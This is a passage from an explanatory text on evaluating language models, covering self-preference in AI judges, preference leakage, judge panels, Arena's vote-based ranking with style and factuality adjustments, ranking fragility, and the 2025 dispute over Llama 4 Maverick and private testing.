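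Chen, Wang and colleagues also tested whether style explained the self-preference. They had DeepSeek-V3, which they removed from the panel for this test, rewrite both models' answers in one style. When that style was "attractive", self-preference fell from 18.7 points to 7.2 for the untuned Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Style probably explains part of the effect. But a strong model may also improve a weak model's prose as it rewrites, and bringing the answers closer in quality would shrink the gap even for a judge that was only guessing.

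### Human ratings and Arena's 70%

People can supply the estimate of quality instead, but subtracting their scores from the judge's isn't enough. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier studies either confused quality with bias or wrongly assumed that models and people use a rating scale in the same way. Their statistical framework states the assumptions under which one can estimate self-bias.

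A small example shows the problem with scales. A judge gives its own answers 8.5 out of 10 on average and another model's answers 7.5. People give the same two sets 7.0 and 6.5. The judge sees a gap of 1.0 and people see a gap of 0.5, so the judge seems to have added half a point for itself. But if this judge spreads all its scores twice as widely as people do, a gap of 0.5 on their scale is a gap of 1.0 on the judge's, and there is no self-preference left to explain. A simple model that allows for this is

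judge's score = a + c × human score + b × (1 if the judge wrote the answer, otherwise 0)

where a is the judge's general generosity, c is how widely it spreads its scores, and b is the self-preference. The estimate of b is only as good as the human ratings. If people miss an error in a rival's confident prose and the judge catches it, the regression may count the judge's accuracy as bias.

*Self-Preference of AI Judges* (Arena, 30 September 2026), the most recent comparison with people, found that model judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans prefer them. The 70% is a relative increase, not the share of comparisons in which judges choose themselves or a gap in percentage points. If people chose a model's answers in 30% of comparisons, a rate 70% higher would be 51%, and if they chose them in 50%, it would be 85%. The ratio alone therefore doesn't tell a developer how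 many points to subtract from a win rate.

Model judges may also differ from human voters for reasons other than self-preference. If model judges favour Markdown more than people do, all of them will choose the answers of a model that writes in Markdown more often than people do, including when that model is the judge. The 70% would be evidence of self-preference in the strict sense if a model also chose its own answers more often than unrelated models chose them.

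### Answers of near-equal quality

Like position bias, self-preference has the most effect when the two answers are close in quality. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore covers only such pairs.

The researchers collected answers from 20 models to 100 AlpacaEval prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10 on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and two answers counted as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 both recommended cleaning a showerhead by tying a bag of vinegar around it, and their answers scored 9.25 and 9.375. For each prompt, each model then compared its own answer with about a dozen equally good ones, judging each pair in both orders. The main measure was how often a model chose its own answer in both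 orders.

To allow for erratic judges, Yang and colleagues subtracted a baseline from pairs that two other models had written. They named one of the two answers as the target and counted how often the judge chose it in both orders. These are the results for seven of the 20 judges:

| Judge | Chose itself in both orders | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +0.307 |
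| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +0.226 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +0.152 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +0.035 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +0.024 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −0.151 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −0.229 |

Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers by a statistically significant margin, nine favoured other models' answers, and three did neither. The intervals are fairly narrow, such as 0.259 to 0.350 for LongCat and −0.270 to −0.183 for Claude. The most capable judges were not reliably the fairest. Two versions of DeepSeek-V3 got very different scores, so a developer can't assume that a new version of a judge will behave like the old one.

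Many of the pairs classed as "equal" probably did have a better answer. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, more than twice the gap that separates "equal" from "unequal". Three human experts grouped 1,000 answers by quality, mostly hard cases near the threshold, and their groups still matched the automatic classification of pairs a respectable 79.8% of the time.

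A bigger problem is that subtracting the baseline, as Yang and colleagues define it, doesn't remove general preferences for style and length, although they write that it does. For any two outside answers, each takes a turn as the target. A judge with a consistent preference, whatever the reason for it, will choose the target in both presentation orders in one of those turns and in neither order in the other. The baseline is therefore half the share of consistent verdicts, apart from sampling noise, so it corrects only for position bias and doesn't show whether a judge favours, for example, bullet points.

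LongCat may therefore choose its own answers because it favours a style it happens to use, and it might favour that style just as much in another model's answer. Claude's negative score may reflect a preference for a style that other models use more, rather than a bias against its own answers. To test this for LongCat, we would need to know how often the other 19 judges chose its answers in the same pairs. The equal scores from GPT-5 and Gemini are some evidence that LongCat's answers had no general advantage, but those two judges scored answers one at a time and may have missed differences that show up side by side.

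The test of basic competence also produced at least one odd result. Yang and colleagues gave each judge 100 pairs with an obvious winner and considered it capable if it got 80 right. GLM-4.5-Air got 52, about what guessing would produce. But its baseline implies that it gave the same verdict in both orders on about 83% of the close pairs, so it can't have been guessing there. One of the tests may have gone wrong for this model.

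### Related models and preference leakage

Many developers who would never let a model judge its own answers might still use another model from the same company as the judge. Models in the same family often share training data and may favour similar answers. There is little evidence on how much this matters. Yang and colleagues say they could not separate self-preference from family preference. They meant to exclude models from the same families as their two scoring models, but the 20 models they tested included two Gemma models from Google, which also makes Gemini, one of the scoring models.

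In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) tested judges trained to have different characters. Judges with different characters scored identical stories differently, but they favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly. They were also no better at recognising the character of a story's author when the author came from their own family.

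Preference tuning can tie a judge to the model it grades more closely than having the same developer does. Developers often use a strong model to write the answers in their training data or to choose the preferred ones. If they then use the same model, or a close relative, as the judge, it is grading a model trained to imitate its answers or to produce answers it rates highly. Researchers call this preference leakage, by analogy with test questions that leak into the training data.

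Suppose model J picks the winners for a preference dataset and also grades the tuned model. J slightly likes answers that end with a short summary. When two answers are otherwise equal and only one has a summary, J picks that one 60% of the time. Before tuning, 20% of the model's answers end with a summary, and afterwards 70% do. Nothing else changes:

| Which answer has a summary | Share of prompts | New model's win rate |
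|---|---|---|
| Only the new model's | 56% | 60% |
| Only the old model's | 6% | 40% |
| Both or neither | 38% | 50% |
| All prompts | 100% | 55% |

The measured improvement is five points with J as the judge, but it would be zero with a judge whose scores aren't affected by summaries. This can happen without J recognising or having written either answer, so a test for self-preference might not find the problem. Using new prompts doesn't help, because the model adds summaries to those answers too, and neither does swapping the order, because J scores the answer with the summary higher in either position.

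GPT-4.1 picked the winners and losers in some of OLMo 3's preference data, so it is a poor choice to grade that model. The size of the resulting bias in its grades is unknown. It could be small if GPT-4.1's judgements mostly match people's, since training on them would then also lead to answers that people prefer.

Chen, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same collection of conversations, then had each model judge its own answers against the other's. Self-preference fell from 10.5 to 2.1 points for Llama and from 2.1 to 1.1 for Qwen. The versions tuned separately by the two companies scored 6.1 and 7.6. The researchers present shared training as a way to reduce bias, and it may do so between these two models. But if the training made them write alike and prefer the same things, both might now favour each other's answers over those of a third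 model that never saw the data, which the experiment did not test.

Self-preference can also affect a whole leaderboard. On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the opponent, so any bias towards its own answers lowers every other model's win rate. If some of those models were trained on GPT-4's answers and write like it, they would lose less and could move up the ranking, whereas an equal bias against all of them would hardly change the order.

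### An unrelated judge, or several

The simplest remedy is to use a judge unrelated to the models being compared, the model that wrote the training answers, and the model that chose the preferred ones. This is worth doing and usually costs nothing extra, but finding such a judge is harder than it sounds because companies seldom publish everything they trained on, and an open dataset may contain answers from several commercial models. An unrelated judge removes one reason for a misleading win rate, but it still has its own preferences, including biases towards length and formatting.

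A developer who has to use a related judge could change its prompt. Yang and colleagues had four of their most self-preferring judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority of the five choices. The bias fell by 31.5% on average, and the judges still identified obvious winners about as well as before. LongCat's bias fell by 69.9%, which accounted for most of that average, and the other three judges improved much less. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning first sometimes made the bias slightly worse, in contrast to the results on maths problems.

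Panels are the more popular answer. If only one judge in three is related to a contestant, the other two should dilute its bias. How well this works depends on the voting rule. Suppose two answers are equally good, an unrelated judge picks either half the time, a related judge picks its relative's answer 70% of the time, and the judges' choices are otherwise independent:

| Panel | Relative's win rate, verdicts averaged | Relative's win rate, majority vote |
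|---|---|---|
| One related judge alone | 70% | 70% |
| One related, two unrelated | 57% | 60% |
| Two related, one unrelated | 63% | 70% |

When two of three judges are related, a majority vote removes none of the bias. Averaging removes more of it in both panels, but neither method removes all of it. A panel with judges from three companies may still include two related judges if both were trained on answers from the same third model.

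Adding judges also does less for random error than people tend to assume. If judges' errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging n of them leaves

ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

of a single judge's error variance. With a correlation of 0.5, three judges leave 67% of it and 21 judges leave 52%. No number of judges can bring it below 50%. Errors that all the judges share, such as a liking for bullet points, don't shrink at all. The panels in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, which did worse than independent judges would have, show that this is a practical problem.

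A larger panel of judges can look more convincing without being more valid. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that agreement among judges, or among repeated samples from one model, is not a reliable sign of a correct verdict, though it is commonly assumed to be. If five judges all favour the same confident style because of their training, their unanimous verdict is mostly evidence that the answer has that style.

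Consensus calibration goes further than averaging by adjusting each judge's scores towards those of the whole panel. If a judge gives its own answers unusually high scores, this removes most of their advantage. The method is cheap because it needs no human ratings. It works if the panel is right on average and the judges' biases point in different directions.

A judge can disagree with the panel for good reasons. Suppose three judges score an answer 9, 6 and 6, and the first judge wrote it. Calibration will lower the 9, which is right if the first judge overrated its own answer but wrong if the other two missed a clever point that the first one caught. The scores are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires outside evidence, such as human ratings.

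## Public votes: how Arena ranks models

Arena collects human judgments on a scale that few developers could pay for. The website opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of the research organisation LMSYS. It later became LMArena, then Arena in January 2026. By February 2026, the public had cast more than 5 million votes. Visitors use the site for free, and the company earns money by selling evaluations to businesses and AI labs, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

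### How a vote works

A visitor types any prompt, and the site shows answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for the left answer, the right answer, a tie or "both are bad". Arena's *How It Works* explains that the models' names appear only after the vote. Visitors can also pick models to compare by name, but Arena leaves those votes out of its rankings, which limits the influence of a model's reputation.

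After a vote, the visitor can continue the conversation with a new pair of models. According to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, both new models receive the winning answer from the previous round as context. Later votes therefore depend partly on what an earlier model wrote.

Unlike the paid raters who evaluated InstructGPT, Arena's voters write their own prompts, so they know what they want, but they don't always know whether an answer is right. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,143 maths prompts from Arena on which two model judges agreed about the correctness of both answers. In 23% of these cases only one answer was correct, and voters picked it 74% of the time. Mistakes were common where the calculation needed precision, as with taxes and discounts.

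Arena discards some votes before it ranks models. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes a filter for very common prompts, which removes about 10% of votes, and another for prompts that try to make a model reveal its name, which removes less than 4%. Since September 2025, Arena has also removed votes from people whose voting patterns look arbitrary.

### From votes to ranks

Arena fits a Bradley-Terry model to the remaining votes and puts the estimated strengths on the chess rating scale. In the version Huang and colleagues describe, a win counts as two wins and a tie as one win and one loss. Arena also gives more weight to battles involving models that appear less often, so that new models with few votes are represented fairly. This weighting widens the confidence intervals.

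The leaderboard shows each model's score with a 95% confidence interval and a "rank spread". Arena calculates the best rank in the spread by counting the models whose whole interval is above this model's interval, and adding one. For the worst rank, it counts every other model whose interval reaches above the bottom of this one, and adds one. Here is an invented example:

| Model | Score | Interval | Rank spread |
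|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1500 | 1494–1506 | 1–2 |
| B | 1492 | 1487–1497 | 1–3 |
| C | 1480 | 1472–1488 | 2–4 |
| D | 1470 | 1466–1474 | 3–4 |

B could be first or third, so its second place is only a best guess. Arena describes two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, but this is too generous to the lower model. A and C count as tied because their spreads both include second place, even though A's whole interval is above C's. To compare two particular models, it's better to look at their intervals.

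### Style control

Arena corrects for several known influences on votes by adding terms to the Bradley-Terry formula. The best-known case is style control, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced in August 2024. For each battle, they measured the difference in length between the two answers, relative to their combined length:

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

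They counted length in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. An answer of 40 tokens against one of 20 gives a z of 0.33, while 520 against 500 gives only 0.02. They did the same for the number of headings, bold passages and lists, and added all four differences to the formula:

P(A wins) = σ(r_A − r_B + γ₁z_length + γ₂z_headings + γ₃z_bold + γ₄z_lists)

Arena estimates the ratings r and the style weights γ together by finding the values that best predict the votes. The style-controlled leaderboard shows only the ratings.

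Suppose A beats B in 60% of battles, and A's answers are always twice as long as B's, with the same formatting. Without style control, a 60% win rate means a log-odds gap of 0.41, or 70 points on Arena's scale. Suppose also that the fit to all the battles gives length a weight of 0.9. Since z is 1/3, length accounts for 0.30 of the gap. The remaining 0.11 equals 18 points, or a win rate of about 53%.

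The length weight of 0.9 comes from battles between other pairs of models, where the relative length of the answers varies from prompt to prompt. In battles between these two models, A's answers are always twice as long, so the fit can't separate the effect of length from A's strength. AlpacaEval estimates a separate length effect for each model, but Arena uses one weight for all models. A model that writes useful extra steps therefore loses as many points in Arena as one that pads its answers to the same length.

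After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is observational and can't rule out that longer answers are also better. They planned randomised trials to address this.

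*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) looked for evidence that the corrected ranking is more accurate, using about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. On 27 July 2026, style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first on Compar:IA, and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

The new order didn't agree better with tests of capability, though many people would find it more plausible. Across 38 models, the raw ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a summary of benchmark results. Controlling for formatting gave 0.70, and controlling for length and vocabulary as well gave 0.64. The difference between 0.72 and 0.70 could easily be chance. GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium were not among the 38 models, so the comparison doesn't show whether their new places are right. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing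 both rankings. This seems sensible, because if a model moves many places under style control, its position depends on how we value presentation.

### Position and familiar companies

Arena's ordinary battles show almost no position bias. Jung and colleagues report that in 135,634 votes from 2025, the left-hand model won 35.8%, the right-hand model won 36.7%, and the rest were ties. Excluding ties, the left-hand model won 49.4%. With so many votes, the difference is probably not chance, but it is too small to matter. On Compar:IA, the left-hand model won 49.94%.

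As with model judges, an even split could still hide opposite biases that cancel out. Arena can't check this by swapping the answers, because each person normally judges a pair only once.

A clearer bias appeared when Arena began collecting votes in a different way. Many visitors use the site to chat with a single model. In March 2026, Arena started converting 10% of these direct chats into battles between two randomly chosen models, and on 12 May it began counting the votes. Arena found two biases in them:

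- Voters favoured the model on the left.
- Models did better when they came from the same organisation as the model that had written the earlier turns.

Arena added a term to the fit for each. In simplified form, with L for the left-hand model and R for the right-hand one,

P(L wins) = σ(r_L − r_R + b × D + c × (S_L − S_R))

where D is 1 if the battle began as a direct chat and 0 otherwise. S is 1 for a model from the same organisation as the earlier turns and 0 for any other. The fit estimates b and c from the votes, much as it estimates the style weights. Arena uses these terms for text, vision, search and document rankings, but the changelog doesn't give the size of either bias.

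The second bias is more serious for a ranking. If the site places models at random, a bias towards the left favours no model overall, but the advantage from earlier turns doesn't cancel out. If many visitors choose to chat with Claude, for example, Anthropic's other models will receive that advantage more often than a small company's models.

Arena calls both effects biases, but the second could include some real quality. A model may continue a conversation better when a related model wrote the first part, and LMArena had already found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro tended to do better when the context came from their own family. People who choose to chat with one company's models may also simply like how those models write. The added term removes all of this from the ratings, whatever the cause. (The bias towards the left is harder to explain. Someone who came to chat may click the first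 answer just to get on with the conversation, but this is a guess.)

### The factuality adjustment

Style control tries to remove the influence of presentation, partly because good presentation can hide errors. In July 2026, Arena introduced an optional ranking that measures the errors directly. Arena takes a random sample of battles and processes them in four steps:

1. A program splits each answer into individual claims and keeps those that someone could check on the web. "The current president of the US is 82 years old" qualifies, but "The current president is doing a good job" does not.
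2. AI search agents look for evidence and estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena adjusts these probabilities using a set of claims whose truth it has already verified.
3. The program averages the probabilities for each answer. The answer with the higher average wins the "factuality battle", and a larger gap counts as a stronger win.
4. A combined Bradley-Terry fit uses both the factuality results and the human votes.

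An answer may contain no claims to check, so Arena needs rules for those cases:

| Which answers make checkable claims | Factuality result |
|---|---|
| Both | The higher average wins |
| One, and its claims are mostly true | Tie |
| One, and its claims are mostly false | That answer loses |
| Neither | None, but the human vote still counts |

By the launch, Arena had labelled over 2 million claims from about 130,000 text battles and 40,000 search battles. In 76% of the text battles, at least one answer made a checkable claim. Text answers contained five on average, and 87% of the claims were true.

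The adjustment reordered the companies as well as individual models. OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models rose or stayed level as factuality counted for more, while Claude and Gemini models fell or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell heavily. Most of the models that voters liked best lost points. Across all models, the correlation between preference and factuality was positive but weak, so a high place on the ordinary leaderboard is only weak evidence of how often a model's claims are true.

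Because the method averages over claims, every claim counts equally, and a wrong drug dose lowers the score no more than a wrong date. An answer with four true claims and one false one scores about 80%, and adding five trivial true claims raises it to about 90%. Tuning a model against this score could therefore encourage a new kind of padding.

### How much should truth count?

The combined fit chooses one rating per model by minimising

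loss = (1 − w) × loss on human votes + w × loss on factuality results

plus a small penalty that discourages extreme ratings. The weight w is 0 for a ranking based only on votes and 1 for a ranking based only on facts. Arena set it at 25%.

Suppose people prefer model P to model Q in 60% of battles, but P wins only 30% of the factuality battles. With just these two models, and ignoring the small penalty, the combined win rate is a weighted average of the two figures:

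| Weight on factuality | P's combined win rate | P's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 70 points |
| 25% | 52.5% | 17 points |
| 40% | 48% | −14 points |
| 100% | 30% | −147 points |

P is ahead at Arena's weight and behind at a weight of 40%. More votes or better fact-checking would make the 60% and 30% figures more precise, but someone would still have to choose the weight by deciding how many false claims a more helpful answer can contain before it stops being the better answer.

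Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains why the company gives factuality a 25% weight. At 25%, a model that often gets facts wrong can't rank near the top, but human preference still counts for most of the score. At 100%, the safest strategy would be to make no claims at all. Arena also describes its fact-checking as more pedantic than most people would be. It suggests that people would choose a very helpful answer whose information is 90% true over a short one that is entirely true, unless the stakes were extremely high.

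These are good reasons to avoid both extremes, but they don't favour 25% over 15% or 40%. The right weight also depends on the request, because a false claim matters more in legal advice than in a restaurant suggestion. The combined fit uses one weight for both and gives each model one rating. Users can't change the weight on the leaderboard, though Arena has published charts showing how models' scores change with the weight.

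Arena converted gaps in truthfulness into wins, and set the steepness of the conversion so that the factuality results vary as much as human votes do. Most human votes are outright wins, so the conversion probably has to be steep, and a modest gap in average truthfulness may count as almost a full win. A gentler conversion would have given factuality less influence at the same 25%.

For AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, Arena has moved further from its original method. Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, assigns models to sessions at random and uses behavioural signals as well as users' votes approving or disapproving of the work. Arena started with five signals, including whether the user praised or complained about the result, whether a correction worked and whether the agent tried to use a tool that doesn't exist. It scored each signal separately and averaged the scores.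 Weighting the signals equally is also a choice, since it treats an attempt to use a nonexistent tool as being as important as a user's dissatisfaction.

### Two votes can change first place

A ranking based on tens of thousands of votes can depend on very few of them. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Trying every set would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the rating gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the ratings. The second fit confirms that the order changes, but the search may miss smaller sets.

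In an older public dataset from Chatbot Arena, removing two of 57,477 votes (0.003%) changed the top-ranked model from GPT-4-0125-preview to GPT-4-1106-preview, which had been second. In those two votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to much weaker models, Vicuna-13B and StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which ranked 43rd and 45th.

Such losses matter so much because, under the Bradley-Terry formula, a loss pulls down a model's rating in proportion to the chance it had of winning. The pull is 0.95 if the model had a 95% chance, compared with 0.5 for a loss to an equal opponent. A careless vote for a very weak model can therefore pull down a strong model's rating almost twice as much as a loss to an equal.

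MT-Bench was much sturdier. Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of its 3,355 human votes, or 2.74%, to replace GPT-4 with Claude-v1 at the top:

| Votes or results | Removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, people | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena, model judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena, people | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Search Arena, people | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
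| MT-Bench, model judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-Bench, people | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench's rankings are less fragile because it uses expert voters and carefully written questions. That may be part of the reason, but MT-Bench also has only six models, some of which differ greatly in strength. They found that rankings are more fragile when scores are closer, and the top two models on Chatbot Arena were successive previews of GPT-4 Turbo. To show that expert voters make the difference, we would need experts and the public to judge the same closely matched models.

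The two-vote result also describes a worst case, since losing two random votes would almost never change the leader. It mainly shows that first place was close to a tie, which readers can usually see from the confidence intervals. Checking the intervals isn't complete protection, however, because in some datasets the sole leader in a ranking based on intervals also lost that position when a small number of votes were removed.

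Deliberate manipulation is a more practical worry. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding a few hundred votes, out of 1.7 million, significantly changed the top of the ranking. Hiding the models' names is only a partial defence, since they also cite researchers who could accurately identify which model had written an answer. Arena's filter for unusual voting patterns should make manipulation harder.

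### Who votes, and on what?

Anyone can vote on Arena, and the company describes its voters as a mix of enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users. Nobody can check this mix from the public votes. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) notes that these votes come without demographic data, so the language of the prompt is the only available sign of a voter's group. Because Arena's voters chose to visit the site and vote, they may differ from the users of any particular product.

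Jung and colleagues sorted the 2025 votes by topic and found that about 30% were about programming and software development. Over 1,000 prompts were only a greeting, such as "hi there". Voters still picked a winner in 79% of these battles, even though the answers often hardly differed. Another 205 prompts asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", a popular test of language models. Arena's filter for repeated prompts should now reduce the influence of such questions.

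The choice of prompts affects the ranking. None of the eight Claude models in the data was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. MiniMax-M1 was 19th overall and first in maths. These rankings use plain win rates, which depend partly on the opponents each model faced, so the exact places are uncertain. A developer building a data analysis tool would still learn more from the data analysis ranking than from the overall one. Arena publishes rankings by occupation and for expert-level prompts, which make up 5.5% of the total.

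Voters' standards have also changed. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes between May 2023 and August 2024 on models that had not changed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. In the 14 pairs that were compared often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

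New voters can't explain the whole rise, because individual voters also became harsher over time. The researchers identified voters by network address, so some "voters" may be several people. The rise remained when they controlled for the prompt's language, content and difficulty. They suggest that people raised their expectations as better models appeared. This fits the results, but the public log doesn't contain the prompts.

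In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that had a winner stayed flat while "both are bad" votes increased. This is reassuring for Arena's rankings because they depend on which answer people prefer. Chen, Zheng and Zhu warn that absolute ratings are less dependable. If a developer asks users whether an answer is acceptable and the approval rate falls, users may have raised their standards while the model stayed just as good. They recommend including a few unchanged models in every round of ratings so the developer can measure the shift in standards and subtract it.

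## Llama 4 and the dispute over private testing

A high place on Arena is good publicity, so companies try out models there before releasing them. Arena enters the unreleased models in battles under codenames and privately tells each company its models' scores. In April 2025, Meta publicised the score of an unreleased model that it had tailored to please voters. Later that month, a group of researchers argued that companies inflate their scores by testing many versions and publishing only the best result.

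### Two versions of Maverick

Meta released two open models that month, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. Meta's announcement listed an Arena score of 1417 for Maverick, which put it in second place, slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. But people who downloaded Maverick got a different model from the one that had earned the score. The released version ranked 32nd when Arena tested it, as The Decoder (2025) reported.

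Arena, then called LMArena, published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. The model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoji. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference", and promised to update its own policies. Meta's announcement, which Willison also quotes, had partly disclosed the difference by crediting the score to an "experimental chat version".

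Voters did prefer the experimental version's answers, and 1417 was a reasonable estimate of how well it did with them. The score was misleading because readers thought it described the model they could download.

Style control moved the experimental version only from second to fifth. If length and formatting had explained its whole advantage over the released version, it would probably have fallen much further. Tone may explain some of the rest. When LMArena added emotional tone and emoji to its correction, the experimental version dropped in the ranking. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of battles. Once the correction included tone, the number of emoji had almost no effect, so voters may have liked the cheerful tone that came with the emoji.

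The released version did better on other tests than its Arena rank of 32nd suggests. When it came out, it ranked 15th of the 101 models on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, according to Epoch's *Llama 4 Maverick*. The two lists contain different models, so the ranks aren't directly comparable.

### Private variants

At the end of April, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that private testing gave a few large companies an unfair advantage. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena, and they say the study grew out of their experience submitting models there.

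They looked for private models by running a script on Arena between January and March 2025 that prompted hidden models for their identities. Arena filters out votes on such prompts, so this shouldn't have affected the rankings. From 5,864 battles, they attributed 27 private models to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. A smaller search of Arena's ranking of models that handle images found another 16 from Meta. They found none from academic labs.

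These counts depend on models naming their maker correctly. The evidence for seven of Meta's 27 models is one to four answers each, but most of the others named Meta many times. LMArena's own *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 pre-release tests in the site's first two years, alongside over 400 public models.

The two sides disagree about whether everyone had the same opportunity. Singh and colleagues believe only some companies knew they could test several variants at once. LMArena replies in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many models as the site had room for, and that large labs submit more because they build more. It also says it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January, two to three times as many as it had for OpenAI or xAI. But LMArena promised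 to state explicitly in a future policy that everyone may test multiple variants, which suggests the existing policy had not made this clear.

LMArena adds that it had always published results only for publicly available models. That claim is hard to reconcile with the experimental Maverick's second-place ranking a few weeks earlier.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

A model's Arena score reflects its strength with Arena's voters plus some luck in the prompts, opponents and voters it happened to get. Suppose a company enters several identical copies of a model and publishes only the highest score. It will be publishing the score of the luckiest copy. If the luck follows a normal distribution, the expected excess is

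excess = m(N) × noise

where noise is the standard error of one score and m(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

| Number of copies, N | 2 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m(N) | 0.56 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.25 |

The excess grows slowly. Going from 20 copies to 50 adds only about a fifth.

Singh and colleagues tested the idea on the live site with two of Cohere's models. They entered two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B without telling Arena that the copies were identical, and two different variants of Aya Vision 32B that had both been candidates for release:

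| Entry | Score | Margin on each side |
|---|---|---|
| Aya Vision 8B, first copy | 1052 | 21 and 22 |
| Aya Vision 8B, second copy | 1069 | 19 and 23 |
| Aya Vision 32B, one variant | 1059 | 18 and 23 |
| Aya Vision 32B, other variant | 1097 | 29 and 25 |

Four other models ranked between the identical copies, and nine ranked between the two variants.

LMArena replied, correctly, that the identical copies' intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise. (It gives their scores as 1069 and 1054.) If the margins are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and two identical models would score at least 17 points apart about one time in four. But a company that publishes only its best score benefits from this noise. With a standard error of 11, publishing the better score of two identical copies adds about 6 points on average.

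The 32B variants probably did differ in how much voters liked them, even though their intervals also overlap slightly. The standard error of the difference between their scores is about 17 points, so chance alone would produce a gap of 38 or more only about 3% of the time. Singh and colleagues describe the two scores as the "extreme ends" of those the variants obtained. That weakens the evidence a little, because the gap overstates the difference if they chose the moment when it was widest.

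### Is the gain 11 points or 100?

LMArena puts the effect of private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues give two much larger figures: about 100 points with 10 variants in their summary of findings, and about 50 points with 20 variants in the main text and an appendix.

The two larger figures, 100 points from 10 variants and 50 points from 20, can't come from the same simulation, because testing more variants can't reduce the expected gain. The first would require scores with a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second only about 27. LMArena had objected to a figure of more than 100 points in the original plot and was discussing corrections with the researchers, so the 100-point figure in the summary probably came from an earlier version. The Decoder repeated that figure as the result of controlled experiments on nearly identical models,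 but no experiment on the live site produced such a gain.

The 11-point and 50-point figures are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. LMArena's figure of 11 points applies to variants that are equally good. With noise of 5 points, the best of 50 such variants would score m(50) × 5 = 2.25 × 5, or about 11 points, above their true strength. The appendix by Singh and colleagues gives 17.7 points for the same case because it assumes slightly more noise, 6.3 points, and uses an approximation that puts m(50) at 2.80. With the exact value of 2.25, their method gives about 14 points, so the two sides nearly agree about identical variants.

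The 50-point figure assumes that some variants really are better than others. If their true strengths have a standard deviation of 25 points, the best of 20 will be about 1.87 × 25, or 47 points, above the average variant. LMArena complains that the researchers chose the spread in their original simulation arbitrarily. That's a fair criticism, since nobody outside the companies knows how much private variants differ. The 38-point gap between Cohere's two 32B variants is consistent with a spread of 25 points, but one pair isn't enough to establish that spread.

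When variants differ both in strength and in luck, the company gains from both. The real share of the gain is

real share = spread² / (spread² + noise²)

where spread is the standard deviation of the variants' true strengths. This gives very different results for the two cases:

| Variants tested | Spread | Noise | Published score above the average variant | Real gain | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
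| 50 identical | 0 | 5 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| 20 different | 25 | 5 | 48 | 46 | 2 |

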